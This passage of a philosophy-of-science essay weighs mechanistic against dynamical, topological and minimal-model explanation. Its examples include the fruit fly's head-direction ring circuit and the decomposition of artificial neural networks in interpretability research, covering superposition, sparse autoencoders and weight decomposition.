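Kaplan and Craver also argue that prediction isn't enough for explanation, as the examples of the barometer and the flagpole's shadow show. Nolen (2013), in *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation*, reports that they also argue that irrelevant detail makes an explanation worse but not a prediction. Adding the flagpole's colour to a calculation of its shadow wouldn't make the answer less accurate, but the colour doesn't belong in an explanation of the shadow.

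Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, had already presented dynamical explanation as a separate style of explanation. They held that a model explains what happens if it describes it accurately and predicts what would have happened in different circumstances. Ross is sympathetic to non-mechanistic explanation but finds that its defenders kept citing predictive success without giving another clear reason why their models explain. Nolen replies on their behalf that the barometer and flagpole examples, in which prediction succeeds without explanation, are too unlike complex scientific models to settle the question.

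The finger equation has an advantage over the barometer because speeding up the fingers causes the switch. By Woodward's standard of invariance, the equation can therefore explain why the switch happened when it did. But it doesn't explain why *b*/*a* falls with speed, or why people's legs keep alternating when they go from a walk to a run.

Haken, Kelso and Bunz partly answered the first of these by deriving the equation from two coupled oscillators, one for each finger. In that derivation *b*/*a* depends on how far the fingers swing, and people make smaller movements as they speed up. But the oscillators are still mathematical, so to find out what couples them, investigators have to study nerves and muscles or, for two people, what each can see.

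### Explaining by network structure

Some critics argue that certain explanations succeed because they leave out what the components are like. The standard example is Königsberg, where seven bridges connected four areas of land. Leonhard Euler showed in 1736 that no walk could cross each bridge exactly once. A walker passing through an area uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg, all four areas had an odd number. The bridges' lengths and materials make no difference to this result.

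In 2010 the philosopher Philippe Huneman called explanations of this kind topological and argued that they account for the robustness of some biological systems. For example, a network in which a few nodes have most of the connections can stay connected after losing many nodes at random, whether the nodes are proteins or species.

Craver replied in 2016 that one can't say whether network models explain without specifying the phenomenon, how the model applies to the system, and which relations count as explanatory. A line between two brain regions may represent nerve fibres or only a correlation between changes in blood flow, and a correlation need not be part of any mechanism. The mathematical inference also works in both directions. One can deduce from the absence of a walk that the city has more than two areas with an odd number of bridges, but this doesn't explain why the city has them.

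When the lines in a network model represent real connections, the model describes how a mechanism is organised. *Network Organization in Health and Disease* (2013) presents graph theory, the mathematics of networks, in this way. On this view, Silberstein and Chemero's networks describe the organisation that lists of parts and operations leave out, so they do not have to be an alternative to mechanistic explanation.

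### Explaining by minimal models

In 2014 Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued that a very simple model can explain why many different systems behave alike, provided someone shows that the differences between the systems are irrelevant. Ross applies this idea to nerve cells. Cells with different ion channels can share the ability to fire at any rate, however slow, when their input is only just strong enough. Near that threshold, mathematicians can reduce detailed models of all these cells to one equation:

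d*θ*/d*t* = (1 − cos *θ*) + (1 + cos *θ*)*r*

*θ* is the cell's position in its firing cycle, and *r* measures how far the input exceeds the threshold. The firing rate is √*r*/π, so it halves when *r* falls to a quarter of its value, and it approaches zero smoothly as *r* does. The equation needs no variable for a channel because cells with quite different channels reduce to the same equation.

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, raises a similar objection to the mapping requirement. It is based on calculations that many parts of the nervous system perform, probably by different physical means. One of these is normalization, in which each cell's response is its input divided by the sum of a constant and the total input to a group of cells. Suppose the constant is 10 and two cells receive inputs of 10 and 20. Their responses are 0.25 and 0.5. If both inputs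 become ten times as strong, the responses rise only to 0.32 and 0.65. Normalization keeps the responses within the cells' limited range while preserving the ratio between them, which is a good reason to normalize no matter which circuit does the dividing.

Such models are strong evidence that not every explanation in neuroscience must map onto components, but they are not evidence that the systems lack components. Ross's equation explains why cells with different channels behave alike, but each cell still fires because of its channels, and the reduction that produces the equation starts from equations describing those channels.

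### What mechanists have conceded

Kaplan had claimed that a model explains better the more relevant detail it includes about the mechanism. Other mechanists have since argued that leaving out detail can improve a model. In 2013 Arnon Levy and Bechtel defended explanations that describe little about the components except how they are connected. An example is the feedforward loop, in which A switches on B, and C turns on only when both are on. Suppose B takes five minutes to respond. A three-minute signal from A then has no effect on C, while a twenty-minute signal turns C on for about fifteen minutes. The loop filters out brief signals, and biologists can explain this without saying which molecules A, B and C are.

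Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini similarly argued in 2016 that an abstract description can capture what many mechanisms have in common. The encyclopedia also includes abstract patterns among the forms of organisation that a mechanism can have. Bechtel and Abrahamsen had already proposed "dynamic mechanistic explanation". Investigators identify the parts and operations by experiment, then use equations to find out how the whole behaves over time. Their main example was the circadian clock, as described by equations such as Goldbeter's.

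With these concessions, mechanists have largely chosen to broaden their account. Silberstein's charge of emptiness would be fair if a description no longer implied anything about the parts. But describing a system as a feedforward loop implies that brief signals would get through if an experimenter kept B switched on.

### The compass in a fly's brain

The circuit that a fruit fly uses to keep track of its heading is the strongest case for combining the two approaches. The theory behind it was first developed for rats, which have cells that fire when the animal faces a particular direction. In the mid-1990s William Skaggs, Kechen Zhang and other theorists imagined these cells arranged in a ring by preferred direction. In their model, cells with similar preferred directions excite one another and the rest inhibit one another, so only one patch of activity, or bump, can persist. Because the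 connections follow the same pattern all the way round, the bump can stay at any point on the ring, and its position represents the heading. Signals about turning move it round the ring.

The ring was a way of drawing the connections, and nobody expected to find a physical ring in a rat's brain. But the fly's brain contains a doughnut-shaped structure, and in 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported a bump of activity there. They held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a ball, and showed it a scene that rotated as it turned. The bump moved round the structure in step with the scene. In darkness it still followed the fly's turns, although errors built up, and it persisted when the fly stood still.

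These observations didn't show that the cells compete, because each cell might have responded separately to its own inputs. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues tested for competition by using light to activate cells at another place on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared. The circuit then maintained the new bump, which moved much as a natural one does. The theory predicts this if nearby cells support one another and activity anywhere inhibits the rest.

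In the same year, two groups identified neurons that move the bump. These neurons' connections are offset around the ring, some clockwise and some anticlockwise. A turn in one direction makes one set more active, which shifts the bump. Wiring diagrams made from electron microscope images and published in 2020 and 2021 contained the main connections the theory required, along with many it had not predicted.

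In 2019 Jonathan Green and colleagues connected the bump to behaviour by shifting it in flies that were keeping a straight course. The flies turned in the direction that would bring it back to where it had been. In 2024 Marcella Noorman and colleagues proved that even a very small ring network can hold the bump at any angle if its connections are finely tuned, though it is then more sensitive to noise and to errors in the tuning. Theorists had assumed that this requires many cells, because a small ring should let the bump settle only at a few fixed positions.

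The heading in this circuit depends on activity around the whole ring, and no single cell stores it. The circuit still has components with different operations, because some cells carry the bump of activity, some inhibit other cells, and some shift the bump. The theory's central variable is the bump's position, which researchers can see and move, so the model, unlike the finger equation, meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement. A wiring diagram alone would not have explained why the bump persists or why there is only one.

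The circuit is also unusually easy to study because it is small, its cell types have distinctive shapes, and geneticists can target many of them separately. *Machine-Likeness and Explanation by Decomposition* argues that decomposition especially suits systems that resemble machines, and this circuit resembles a machine more than most nervous tissue does. Other parts of the brain may be closer to Wimsatt's causal thickets. Silberstein and Chemero said only that decomposition sometimes fails, so one success doesn't refute them. It does show that an explanation can depend on the dynamics of a whole network and still have components.

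### Units with many functions

The obvious parts of an artificial neural network are its units, but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that units, weights and attention heads often fail to match any one meaningful role. Many researchers suspect that networks use superposition, in which each feature has its own pattern across several units, so that a network can represent more features than it has units. For example, two units can represent three features:

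| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the corresponding number in that feature's row and adding the results. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a layer that ignores negative values will detect only A. If A and B are both present, their activations add up and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B each appear at half strength. The scheme works well only when few features are present at once.

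Unit 1 contributes to all three features, so silencing it disturbs all three. The network therefore does not decompose well into units, but researchers can instead treat the three patterns as components and change the activations along one pattern at a time. This requires mechanists to accept components that share units, which their minimal definition allows. The changes are still not fully separate, because adding A also lowers the readings for B and C.

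Researchers still have to find the right patterns, and the sparse autoencoders they often use give results that depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones, and nothing in the method determines where to stop. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues reported that larger autoencoders found some features that smaller ones had missed entirely. They also used a second autoencoder to break down some features of a large one, and a feature for Einstein divided into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that autoencoders do not find a single standard set of units.

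In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed dividing a network's weights into parts, instead of its activations. They look for parts that are as simple as possible and add up to the original weights, with only a few parts mattering for any given input. This fits the idea of a mechanism well, since the weights determine what the network does with its activations. They first tested the method on small networks where they already knew what the parts should be, so the results don't show that large language models divide as neatly.

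Williams and colleagues question whether researchers should look for one true decomposition. They recommend judging each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Biologists choose between organs, cells and molecules according to what they want to know. Similarly, one set of parts might be best for controlling a network's output and another for understanding how it handles new inputs.

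They also warn that "feature" has two meanings, which philosophers would call the vehicle and the content of a representation. The vehicle is something inside the network, such as a unit or a pattern across units, and the content is what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Whether a network represents bridges and which part of it does so are separate questions, and researchers need different experiments to answer them.

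Pluralism explains feature splitting well, because a broad feature and its narrower subdivisions can both be real, just as a cell and its channels are. It helps less when two decompositions are equally fine-grained but predict different results from the same intervention, since at least one of them must be wrong whatever its purpose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used artificial data in 2026 to show that good reconstruction can't settle which is right either. A better test is to apply Burnston's standard to each proposed part, by changing the part across a wide range of inputs and recording where its effect stays the same. If the effect changed with almost every input, and no manageable list of contexts captured the changes, researchers would have good reason to think the part isn't a separate component of the network.
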